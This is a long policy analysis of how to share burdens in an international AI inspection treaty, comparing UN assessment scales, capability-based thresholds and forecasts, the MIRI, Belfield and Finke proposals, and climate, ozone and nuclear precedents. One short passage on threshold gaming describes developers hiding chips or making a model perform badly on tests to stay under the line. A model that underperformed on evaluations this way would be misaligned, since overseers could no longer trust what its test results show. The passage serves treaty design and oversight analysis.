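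| State | Share (%) | Yearly payment | Roughly, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000 | $132 million | 38 cents |
| China | 20.004 | $120 million | 8.5 cents |
| Japan | 6.930 | $42 million | 34 cents |
| Germany | 5.692 | $34 million | 41 cents |
| India | 1.106 | $6.6 million | 0.5 cents |
| Norway | 0.653 | $3.9 million | 70 cents |
| Ethiopia (a least developed country) | 0.010 | $60,000 | 0.04 cents |

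Japan is the best example of a rich state that would pay a lot without having a frontier developer. Japanese companies build language models, but none is close to the American leaders. Japan would still pay more than any state except the United States and China.

China, which has frontier laboratories, would pay a large share even though the World Bank still classed it as a middle-income country in 2025. The scale starts from a state's total income, and the low-income cut does little for a country whose income per head is now close to the world average. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the new scale took China's share above 20% for the first time. Per person, however, China pays less than an eighth of what Norway pays. Some members of the UN Committee on Contributions want income per head to count for more, which would probably help China.

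The problem is more serious for a state that reaches the frontier while it is still poor. In 2000 China's share of the UN budget was about 1%, and India's is 1.106% today. If an Indian developer caught up with the leaders next year, inspectors would have to start work in India at once, but India's payment would stay at $6.6 million until its income changed.

Wealth is a poor proxy for contribution to AI risk. The United States and China host nearly all the frontier developers but would pay only 42% of the bill under an ability-to-pay rule, while most of the rest would come from states that have never trained a frontier model. Wealth can be a better proxy in climate policy, and McLaughlin's thesis on climate burdens defends ability to pay both in its own right and as a proxy for historical responsibility.

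The UN already charges the five permanent members of the Security Council a premium for peacekeeping, on the grounds that they have a special responsibility for international peace. The United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations* lists the American share for 2025 as 26.16% and the Chinese share as 23.79%, both about 19% above the regular rate. The premium funds discounts for poorer states. If an AI treaty charged a similar premium to states that host frontier developers, the United States would pay about $157 million and China about $143 million. India would start paying the premium as soon as one of its developers reached the frontier. Payments would no longer depend only on ability to pay, but the premium would fix the worst anomaly without anyone having to measure past contributions.

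### Paying for other people's recklessness

Japan could object that it would be paying for a danger that other countries' firms created. Caney answers the climate version of this objection by considering the alternatives. The wealthy could pay, the poor could pay, or nobody could pay, in which case the victims suffer the harm. In the cases he has in mind, every option burdens people who did nothing wrong, so the objection can't by itself rule out making the wealthy pay. The wealthy also have the weakest complaint, since they can pay and remain comfortable.

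This reply is convincing for the Remainder. It is much less convincing when an identifiable, solvent firm caused the damage by skipping its safety tests, because there is then a fourth option of making that firm or its government pay. If Japan has to share that bill, the culprit pays less for no good reason. The reply therefore supports using ability to pay as a backstop, but not in every case.

Another objection is that a state's payment doesn't depend on how its firms behave. Suppose careless developers in a state with a 20% share force the inspectors to do an extra $10 million of work. That state pays $2 million of it and the others pay $8 million. Under contributor-pays it would pay the full $10 million, so its government would have five times as much reason to make the developers behave. (Shue worries about a different incentive, that progressive charges discourage people from growing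 rich. Inspections would cost the United States less than a thousandth of one per cent of its income, so nobody need worry about that here.)

Negotiators can restore the incentive by splitting the bill. The scale could fund the routine inspections that every treaty needs, while a state whose firms break the rules pays for the extra visits and the damage. Insurers similarly charge careless drivers more. The incentive would still be weaker for risks that inspectors can't trace to anyone, but contributor-pays can't assign those costs either.

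Some governments would also dislike the suggestion that their payments are charity. If rich states pay because they can spare the money, their legislators may treat the payment as foreign aid and cut it in a bad year. They would also expect gratitude, though a poor state owes little for protection against a danger it did nothing to create. But a payment based on wealth can be obligatory, as income tax is. Article 17 of the UN Charter obliges members to pay what the General Assembly assesses, and under Article 19 a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote there. Rich states would also be paying for their own protection.

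An obligation doesn't guarantee payment, though. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*, the UN secretary-general blamed the organisation's cash shortages on late or missing payments from certain members, particularly the United States. In June 2026 the General Assembly had to change its financial rules to ease the shortage. An inspectorate that relied on one state for 22% of its budget would have the same weakness. That state would also be home to most of the inspected firms, and could delay inspections by paying late.

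### What money can't stop

Climate negotiators learned early to separate paying for emissions cuts from making them. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998), an American research group, proposed three criteria for dividing countries' obligations: responsibility for emissions, standard of living (or ability to pay), and opportunity to reduce emissions. A rich country that already ran on hydroelectric power could pay a lot but had few cheap cuts left to make, while a poorer country with old coal plants could cut a lot if someone else paid.

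For AI, the gap between the two abilities is much wider. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so every rich state can reduce climate change a little by cutting its own emissions. But Norway has no frontier training runs to stop. It could hire a hundred inspectors, but they would need the latecomer's consent to enter its data centres, and neither they nor Norway could make the latecomer's firms switch off their chips.

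Money can reduce some of the harm directly. The rich bystander could pay to replace the old control equipment in the poor bystander's power grid without the agreement of the pioneer or the latecomer. Caney makes a related point about climate change. To pay for sea walls, governments only need to know where the walls should go and who can afford them, but to prevent further warming they also need to know which activities cause it. Similarly, governments can fund stronger power grids without knowing who trains which models, but to prevent dangerous training runs they need to know where those runs take place.

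Rich states could offer to pay the latecomer to stop, but the offer would probably fail. There is a precedent in the Montreal Protocol's fund, which helps poorer countries with the cost of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But those countries could buy substitutes that did much the same job, and there is no safe substitute to buy for being ahead in AI. A firm that expects a model to earn $20 billion would not give it up for a share of a $600 million fund, and its government may value the military advantage more than any payment. Payments would also tempt other states to start large training runs in order to be paid to stop.

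A state without a frontier developer may still have power over chip production that money can't buy. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands pays just 1.298% of the UN's regular budget, but it can make it much harder for another country to produce its own chips by refusing export licences. Japan has some of the same power through its makers of chip materials and equipment. A treaty that required only money from these states would leave out their most useful contribution, which is control over these exports.

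## Should duties follow current and projected capability alone?

From the start, the pioneer in the inspection talks has wanted to base duties on capability. In its view, negotiators should ask which states' developers can build dangerous systems, or soon will be able to, and ignore who published what in 2017, who has profited since and who is rich. This position is very strong for restraint duties but much weaker for funding duties.

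### The case for forgetting who started it

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The worst harm would come from systems that nobody has built yet.
2. Only a state whose developers could build such a system can prevent that harm by holding them back.
3. The system would be just as dangerous if it came from a state with a clean record.
4. So every state with capable developers should hold them back, whatever it did before.

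AI differs most from climate change at step 1. Gases that countries emitted decades ago are already warming the planet, but the AI systems that most worry negotiators don't exist yet.

Step 3 is central to the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop anyone building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe. They argue that such a system would threaten everyone wherever it appeared, so a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China paused too, the next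 country would probably take a couple of years.

With gaps this short, exempting a latecomer would be reckless. Suppose the pioneer's firms stop training on 1 January. The latecomer's firms are six months behind and have a two-year exemption because of their state's clean record. If they match the pioneer's old pace, they catch up at the start of July and spend the remaining eighteen months of the exemption building systems that the pioneer gave up as too dangerous.

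A follower can also do harm without catching up with the leaders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research organisation that measures AI progress, gives an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. On Epoch's measure of cyber capability, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models, whose weights are not public.

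Capability is also easier to check than history. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre this year, but nobody can say precisely how much a 2017 paper added to today's risk. (The International Court of Justice has also linked how much care a state owes to its capability.)

The risk argument doesn't settle who should pay. If a gas pipe leaks, the person nearest the valve should close it, even if somebody else broke the pipe, but needn't pay for the repair. Similarly, the latecomer may have to give up a model that would have earned its firms billions, but the pioneer may owe it compensation.

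Defenders of capability-based duties could answer that states should pay a fee for each large training run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees. If the pioneer's firms carried out six of the year's ten large runs and the latecomer's firms the other four, the pioneer would pay $360 million of the $600 million inspection bill and the latecomer $240 million. This would be a sensible way to pay inspectors, but the fee is justified because the firms' training creates the need for inspectors, which is the contributor-pays principle applied to present conduct. The fee also would not fund improvements to the poor bystander's power grid or repairs of damage from earlier systems.

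### Three proposals and their thresholds

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same limits on AI training for every member state, based on how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, a training run uses. It bans runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Developers must report a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP in advance, and can begin it only when American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve. Smaller runs need no permission.

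The cap is very low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 21 times as much computing power to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach the cap, so 128 could reach it in three months. At 2025 prices, 128 chips cost about $4 million. Electricity, networking and skilled staff would add to that, but even the poor bystander could probably find the money. The claim that only a handful of states need to restrain their developers is therefore true only if negotiators set the cap high. Under a cap as low as MIRI's, nearly every state would need to promise to restrain its developers.

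The draft does name the United States and China for other purposes. They are the first members of its Executive Council, where each has a veto. Council members also pay the regular budget and decide the shares themselves. The two states would pay the whole inspection bill until other states joined the Council, compared with 42% under the UN scale.

The draft uses past conduct mainly as a clue to present ability. Data centres that once trained frontier models might need closer monitoring, and inspectors could interview researchers who used to work in areas that the treaty restricts. Both measures could apply even if no one had done wrong.

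*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) assumes a similar limit on the computing power used for training. The assumed signatories, the NATO countries and China, all have the same cap regardless of their history. Most of the paper is about when and how to relax the limit.

The proposal by Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, has four parts:

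- Governments require developers to give notice of training runs above a threshold, initially about $10^{26}$ FLOP, and to share the results of safety tests.
- An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) harmonises these national rules and monitors compliance.
- Under a chips agreement, only states that comply with the agency's rules may import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips.
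- The United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together, in partnership with companies.

Here too the duties depend on computing power, but the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have special roles because they control the supply of advanced chips and could decide who gets them. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. A state's earlier record in AI doesn't affect its access to chips, and a state that breaks the rules can regain access by complying again.

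None of the three proposals gives a state heavier duties because it developed AI first. But researchers wrote them mainly to prevent disasters, not to divide the burden among states, so the proposals are poor evidence of what governments would think fair.

The proposals also differ on whether the threshold should rise. Belfield expects it to rise so that it continues to cover only a small number of frontier systems. The MIRI draft tries to cover whatever is dangerous, so its cap would stay where it is or might have to fall. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, and at that rate a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in five years' time could produce a model that would need about $2.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP today. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods, whereas Finke accepts that AI would keep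 improving under a cap on computing power.

### How to write a forecast into a treaty

If duties begin only when a state's developers reach the capability threshold, inspectors may arrive after the training run has finished. A duty based on projected capability begins earlier, and its drafters have to settle four details.

**The indicator** is what the forecasters predict. Computing power is useful because inspectors can count chips before training starts, but it can mislead badly. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The model scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Six months later Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148.2 with about $5.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly one eighty-sixth as much. Epoch calls its figure for Grok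 4 speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Test scores measure danger more directly, but nobody can score a model that doesn't exist yet, so forecasters would probably need to use both.

**The forecast horizon** is how far ahead capability is projected. It should be at least as long as a state needs to prepare for a large training run. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre build so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build would take 12 months. The paper uses these times to decide how much notice a state should give before leaving the treaty, but they suit a forecast horizon equally well.

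**The trigger** is how likely the crossing must be before the duty begins. If $C_i(t+h)$ is the capability that state $i$'s developers will have after a horizon of $h$ months, $T$ is the threshold and $p$ is the required probability, the duty begins when

$$\Pr\big(C_i(t+h)\ge T\big)\ge p$$

If $p$ is set at 10%, the duty will begin early for many states, including some that will never reach the threshold, but at 90% it will often begin too late.

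**The review** covers how often forecasters update their forecast and how a state's duty can end. They should update it often, because an AI forecast goes out of date within months.

A clause might read: "A state shall declare its large data centres and admit inspectors if the technical body forecasts at least a 25% chance that the state's developers will be able to exceed the threshold within 12 months. The body shall repeat the forecast every six months. The duty shall lapse after two successive forecasts below 25%."

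### When does a follower cross the line?

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a rough idea of how such a clause would work. Epoch AI first put the average lag at three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had been four months behind on average, or 8 points. Open and closed models are only stand-ins for latecomers and pioneers, since OpenAI has released some open-weight models and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. Finke compares countries directly and assumes that China is around seven months behind the United States.

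Suppose that on 1 January the leader's best model scores 170 and the follower's scores 162. Both gain 2 points a month, so the follower is always 8 points, or four months, behind.

| Rule | The leader's duty begins | The follower's duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 180 | 1 June | 1 October |
| Fixed threshold of 180, forecast four months ahead | 1 February | 1 June |
| Moving threshold, 10 points below the leader | 1 January | 1 January |
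| Moving threshold, 5 points below the leader | 1 January | Never, while the gap stays at 8 points |

The forecast horizon in the second row equals the follower's lag, so the follower's duty begins on the day the leader's model reaches 180. Inspectors then have four months to prepare before the follower's model reaches 180.

The 5-point moving threshold is a poor rule for restraint. At the end of the year the follower's model scores 186, well above the fixed rule's danger level, but the follower still has no duty because the leader's model has reached 194. The follower would acquire a duty only if it narrowed the gap or the leader stopped. If the leader stopped on 1 January, the moving threshold would stay at 165, and the follower would cross it by the middle of February.

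*How far behind is open-source AI? (2026)* measures both kinds of distance on a different index. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. GLM-5.2 would therefore have counted as capable under a threshold set at GPT-5.4's score, but not under one set 5 points below the leader's.

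A moving threshold could still be useful for a funding duty. Negotiators might reasonably charge more to whichever states are near the frontier, much as the UN charges permanent members of the Security Council more for peacekeeping. Duties of restraint should depend on a fixed threshold, because a model that can attack a power grid is just as dangerous after someone else builds a more capable one.

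Actual lags are much less regular than the example's, and they depend on where negotiators draw the line. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI in August 2025, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, eight and a half months later. If the line were 151 instead of 150, GPT-5 would have fallen short, and the lag would have started with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which crossed 151 in November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6. Moving the line by one point therefore changes the lag by more than three months, yet one point is well within Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5, which runs from 146.4 to 157.6. The example also assumes progress of two points a month, about twice OpenAI's pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the dates in the table show how the rules work and are not predictions.

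### Forecasts that missed

AI forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In 1965 the American economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would, within twenty years, be capable of any work a man can do. In 2021 forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to score about 13% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, but it scored 50%.

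Computing thresholds have also become outdated. Belfield chose $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024 because it was larger than any training run so far, and expected independent evaluations to begin in earnest with models such as GPT-5. Epoch later estimated, speculatively, that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took $6.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train. If that is right, a duty that began at $10^{26}$ FLOP would not have covered it. Kimi K2.5 would have fallen much further below the threshold, although it scored only about two points lower than GPT-5.

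Errors about the lag matter too. Suppose the forecasters in the example believe Finke's figure of seven months, but the follower is really four months behind. They expect it to reach 180 on 1 January of the following year, but it gets there on 1 October, three months early. Forecasters could also underestimate the lag. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public tests underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If public tests showed a lag of four months, the real lag might be nearer eight, and forecasters who relied on those tests would expect the follower to reach 180 about four months before it did.

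Even an observed threshold crossing can be misleading because of a winner's curse, according to the same analysis. When many models have uncertain scores, the first to cross the threshold tends to be one whose score was high by luck. A treaty could require a second test, or a second model above the threshold, before imposing heavy duties.

If forecasters overestimate a state's capability, inspectors spend a year visiting some data centres without finding much, but if they underestimate it, a developer may finish a dangerous model before anybody checks. This is a good reason to impose light duties, such as declaring chips and admitting inspectors, even when the forecast is fairly uncertain. A ban on training is far more burdensome, so it should wait for better evidence, such as a developer's own plans for a training run above the cap.

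The forecasters' independence also matters. The pioneer's government has a reason to exaggerate the latecomer's progress, because that brings its rival under inspection sooner, while the latecomer has a reason to understate it. An international body with a published method would help, but it would still depend on both states for much of its information.

### Guilty of nothing yet

A state could fairly complain that duties based on a forecast hold it responsible for something it hasn't done. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips but lacked effective rules for frontier AI when he wrote, could resent limits on their access. An inspection treaty might require a rich state that has not developed frontier AI to open its data centres merely because it could afford enough chips to train a large model, even if nobody there intends to.

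This complaint is weak for light duties. A company needs a licence before it opens a nuclear power station, and requiring one doesn't imply that the company has caused an accident. A duty to declare chips is similar, provided that it applies to every state above the capability threshold and that a state can leave the list when its forecast changes.

The complaint is much stronger when a forecast can justify force. The MIRI draft lets a member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state is trying to develop superintelligence or imminently intends to. These can include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft also assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort, and the Executive Council would review each action. But a review after an air strike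 would do little for a state that had only been planning a hospital computer network. An attack requires a far more reliable forecast than an inspection does.

### What a threshold rewards

Any duty that begins at a threshold gives states a reason to appear below it. A developer could stop a training run just short of the cap, spread training over many small groups of chips, or tell its model to do badly on tests. If the indicator is a public score, the developer could keep the model unreleased. Epoch's table lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind with no ECI score. A rule based on such scores would burden a latecomer that releases its models and miss one that keeps them secret.

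Scher and colleagues propose rules to make chips difficult to hide. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, and members could not split groups up to avoid this. Whistleblowers could get asylum, and each state could face up to 20 inspections a year at suspected sites. They think intelligence services can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000, but that finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. This is a problem for the proposal because a group of 128 chips, only just above that level, could still break its cap in three months.

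States have less incentive to hide if being above the line gets them something they want. In both Belfield's proposal and the MIRI draft, states that accept oversight can buy advanced chips and states that refuse generally can't. A latecomer might then prefer to declare its data centres. Access to chips is a weaker incentive for a state that can make its own, or that cares more about a secret military system than about imports.

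### One cap, two very different positions

An identical cap can leave states in very unequal positions. The MIRI draft allows people to keep using models trained before the treaty began. xAI could therefore keep selling Grok 4, while a latecomer could train new models with only about a five-hundredth as much computing power. This is a kind of grandfathering, because the states that built the largest models before the cap can keep using them and nobody else may build models as large. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty also froze the position of the states that had tested a weapon by a certain date. The AI treaty could also ban the use of old models, but states could hardly enforce the ban for models with open weights.

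The pioneer would also give something up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the downsides of their agreement, since American firms would forgo the better models they expected to build next. If latecomers are only four to eight months behind and can use the best open-weight models, a frozen lead may have little commercial value. Its military value could be greater, and a state that has been gaining quickly will still dislike being told to stop just before it catches up.

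The rules on chips may be harder on latecomers than the cap. Under the MIRI draft, monitored factories could keep making AI chips, though the Executive Council could limit their yearly output. The draft also restricts research into better chips and better ways of making them. Members need the Executive Council's unanimous approval to transfer equipment for making AI chips, and the Council considers whether the receiving state might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. China could veto American requests in return, but India could not unless it joined the Council.

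Periodic review is the usual answer to these complaints. Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions under which developers could safely resume. If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues provide for a review conference every three years. All the parties could attend, but only the Executive Council could amend the treaty, so latecomers outside the Council could complain about the limits but not lift them.

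If the limits have a fixed end date, developers can spend the time before it preparing for a burst of development afterwards, as Finke warns. The pioneer's firms, with more chips and more money, would probably prepare better than the latecomer's. Negotiators could instead relax the cap in stages, first letting the latecomer train a model as capable as the pioneer's best existing one, with inspectors present. That would add another dangerous system, though not a more dangerous kind than those already in use.

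States could also share the benefits of AI in exchange for restraint. The MIRI draft encourages particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, and allows exceptions to the cap for work such as medical technology. Belfield's agency would monitor compliance, promote AI research and share access to it. He also mentions French proposals for a €500 million public-interest AI fund and for help with computing infrastructure in developing countries. If the latecomer's hospitals could use the pioneer's best models cheaply, the cap would do them little harm. The latecomer's army would gain much less, since generals are unlikely to rely on a rival's servers. And if capability is the only basis for duties, the pioneer, which would bear most of the cost of cheap access, could ask why it owes the latecomer anything beyond equal treatment.

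## How have earlier treaties used history and capability?

Earlier treaties usually took history into account, but in opposite ways. The climate treaties placed heavier duties on states with a long record of emissions. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed states that had already tested bombs to keep them. The ozone treaty gave states that had hardly used the harmful chemicals ten extra years to give them up.

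### The climate lists

The UNFCCC assigned duties using lists of named states. Annex I listed the developed countries and the former communist countries of Europe, and Annex II listed only the richer members of that group. Every party had to report its emissions and plan how to limit them. Annex I parties also had to take the lead in limiting emissions, with the aim of returning to their 1990 levels, and Annex II parties had to give developing countries money and technology.

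The lists fitted the history of emissions fairly well. According to figures Rajamani cites, developed countries emitted 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries emitted 0.4%. But states put themselves on the lists, without any calculation of total emissions, and the result roughly matched OECD membership at the time. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996, and Singapore is now richer per head than most of Annex II, yet neither is in Annex I.

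The 1997 Kyoto Protocol applied the distinction by setting binding emissions targets for 37 states and the European Union, averaging 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. It set no targets for developing countries.

Kyoto is the usual example of history as a burden, but it also rewarded history. If a state emitted $E_i$ in 1990 and had to cut by a fraction $c_i$, its allowance for the five years was

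$$A_i=5\,(1-c_i)\,E_i$$

The Kyoto Protocol set targets of a 7% cut for the United States and 8% for Switzerland. Americans had emitted about 25 tonnes a head in 1990 and the Swiss about 8, so the targets left roughly 23 tonnes a year for each American and 7 for each Swiss. Giving larger future entitlements to those who already hold or use more is called grandfathering. Neumayer's emission debt would have given smaller entitlements to those who had emitted more.

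An AI treaty that required every state to cut its training computation by 20% from the 2026 level would likewise leave the pioneer with the largest allowance, because its firms had used the most. If negotiators chose a baseline year that hadn't finished yet, firms would have a reason to train as much as possible before it ended. The choice of year can also give a state a windfall. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and its economy had shrunk so much since the Soviet collapse that it had allowances to spare without any climate policy.

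Kyoto's division between developed and developing countries was politically fragile. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. China, which had no target, became the largest annual emitter in about 2006. A second round of targets covered 2013 to 2020, but the amendment that created it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020.

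The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the words "developed" and "developing" but dropped the lists of which states were which. It doesn't define either term, so a state can decide for itself which it is. Every party has to submit a climate plan, but each writes its own, which Rajamani describes as "self-differentiation". The old division survives mainly in finance. The Cambridge International Law Journal's *Dynamic Differentiation and Common but Differentiated Responsibilities under the Paris Agreement* points out that one group of states must still pay and another is entitled to receive. Membership of the groups is therefore still disputed, and the Center for Global Development's *Not Fit for Purpose* argues that the classifications have to change.

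A fixed list would go out of date much faster in AI. China overtook the United States in annual emissions about fourteen years after signing the UNFCCC, whereas the leading AI developers are months ahead of their followers.

### What the Court did with history

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, had led the campaign for it. Advisory opinions aren't binding, but the unanimous vote makes this one hard for governments to dismiss. Rajamani, who acted as external counsel for Vanuatu, argues that the Court settled some old disputes about common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) and avoided others.

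The Court settled that history counts. In paragraph 148 it described CBDR as a way of distributing burdens equitably, taking into account "historical and current contributions to cumulative [greenhouse gas] emissions" as well as current capabilities and national circumstances. Rajamani considers this a significant move, because the texts of the climate treaties gave it so little support. The parties to those treaties had used the phrase "historical responsibility" in only one decision, at Cancún in 2010. The Mexican hosts had drafted that text themselves and offered it on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and the Court didn't rely on that decision.

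In the AI talks, a latecomer that can't get the word "historical" into the treaty might therefore accept vague wording and hope that a court will one day interpret it to include past contribution. The pioneer, anticipating this, will probably insist on a sentence that explicitly excludes it.

The Court also held, in paragraph 226, that a state's status as developed or developing is not static and depends on its current circumstances. It placed states on a spectrum from the most developed, with large past emissions and plenty of resources, to the least developed. States that have advanced considerably since 1992 fall in between, and some of them now emit a great deal and have the means to address it. The Court did not name any of these states, but China is the obvious example.

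The Court relied on history when it discussed how states should share burdens, but not when it discussed the care that each state must take. Under customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent significant environmental harm. The Court reasoned in paragraphs 290 to 292 that the more capacity a state has, the more it must therefore do. It did not say whether a state with a long record of emissions must take more care than an equally capable state without one. Rajamani calls the omission "telling". She also explains why including past contributions would have been awkward. The Court would have had to decide whether they count only for harm to something everyone shares, like the atmosphere, or also when one country pollutes its neighbour's river, and whether they count for every kind of environmental harm or only climate change.

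This division resembles the one that makes most sense for an AI treaty, in which capability determines who must be careful and history helps determine who pays. But the Court, like climate negotiators, uses "capability" to mean resources such as money, trained staff and working institutions. Under that meaning, a rich state with no frontier developer would have to take great care over any data centre on its territory, while a poor state with a frontier developer could plead a shortage of inspectors. The Court also accepts that a state without the resources to obtain and act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to take precautions. For AI, that would leave a dangerous gap, although the Court did say that all states face a more demanding standard when serious harm is highly probable.

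In paragraphs 159 to 161, the Court declined some governments' request to apply the polluter-pays principle. The climate treaties don't contain the principle, and states haven't accepted that it applies directly between them unless a treaty says so. The Court cited a 2004 arbitration between the Netherlands and France over salt pollution in the Rhine. It left open the possibility that strict liability for hazardous acts is developing in international law. So even for greenhouse gases, where the case for making contributors pay is strongest, a state can't demand payment from another on that principle alone. AI negotiators who want pioneers to pay will have to write the principle into the treaty.

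### Judges who wanted more, and a missing method

Several judges supported the opinion but added criticisms, which Rajamani summarises. Judge Yusuf accused the Court of trying to "draw a formalistic veil" over the differences between states' contributions. Vice-President Sebutinde thought that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) should have led to additional obligations for developed countries. Judge Xue complained that the Court had left CBDR with only a "nominal effect" because the Court never showed how to use it in interpreting the treaties.

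Xue also objected to the spectrum. By her count there are 40 developed states, 44 least developed ones and 110 in between, and she saw no specific criteria for the middle group and no basis for it in the treaties. She noted that emissions per head in most of these countries remain relatively low, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Climate Protection and the Global North South Divide*. Rajamani replies that none of the categories in the climate treaties ever had proper criteria. That is true, but it supports writing criteria more than it supports adding another vague category. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by using a measured threshold, although measuring would be difficult.

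The Court was unanimous, but some of its judges disagreed about how much history should matter. In a joint declaration, Judges Bhandari and Cleveland put the emphasis on capabilities and national circumstances, and warned that CBDR is not a "get-out-of-jail card".

Even if history carried great weight, a judge would need a way to turn it into shares. The ICJ said that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, including both past and current emissions, and that a court can allocate part of the responsibility to each state when several cause an injury. But Tonmoy Halder, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026), observes that the Court left the hardest part, a workable method, for others to solve. Columbia Law School's climate law blog similarly objects that the Court based the duty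 to cooperate on unequal obligations without specifying how to quantify them.

The Court's own practice offers little help in dividing responsibility. The case it used as authority concerned a war with many participants, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo sought more than $11 billion from Uganda for the damage. In 2022 the Court awarded $325 million, in round sums for broad types of damage. Judges in the case of the power cut might likewise order the latecomer to pay 40 units without explaining how they chose that figure.

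Halder thinks the opinion confirms that states can be held accountable for their historical contributions, partly because the Court said that missing an expired Kyoto target may still be a wrongful act. This seems too broad. A Kyoto target was a binding promise about the years from 2008, and the Court insisted that the wrongful act is breaking an obligation, not emitting. Britain broke no such promise when its factories emitted in 1900, and the United States broke none when Google published the Transformer in 2017. Under the general law of state responsibility, there is therefore probably no responsibility from 2017 to divide.

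An agreed method would also need somebody to apply it. Under the Paris Agreement, each state explains for itself why its plan is fair. Every five years the parties review only their collective progress, so nobody tells a particular state that it has done too little. An AI treaty with the same design could endorse historical responsibility without ever holding a particular state to it.

### A bomb before 1967

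The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, divides its members by whether they had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Article IX(3) defines those that had as nuclear-weapon states. They are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, but the treaty doesn't require them to give up their own by any date. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspections.

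The Non-Proliferation Treaty classifies states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, rather than by their present capability, and no later event can change a state's category. India tested its first device in May 1974, seven years too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, and has never joined. Ukraine had thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but it joined the treaty in 1994 as a non-nuclear state and sent the warheads to Russia.

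In return, Article IV protects non-nuclear members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice went further and held unanimously that states must bring those negotiations to a conclusion. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. But all five nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals, and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament.

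A cap on AI at present levels would resemble this bargain quite closely if it exempted existing models, as the MIRI draft's cap does. The pioneer would keep its best models, much as the five nuclear powers kept their bombs. The latecomer's status would depend on how far its firms had got by a cutoff date, which it might have missed by only a few months.

The test negotiators chose would matter as much as the date. If the test were whether a state had trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, the United States would qualify with Grok 4, but China might not qualify with Kimi K2.5. Both would qualify under a test based on scores, because the two models scored about the same. A nuclear explosion was much harder to dispute, because other countries could detect it.

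The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to test a bomb to qualify. If AI negotiators grant any privilege to existing models, they should also choose a past date, because a future one will start the kind of race to build models that they want to stop.

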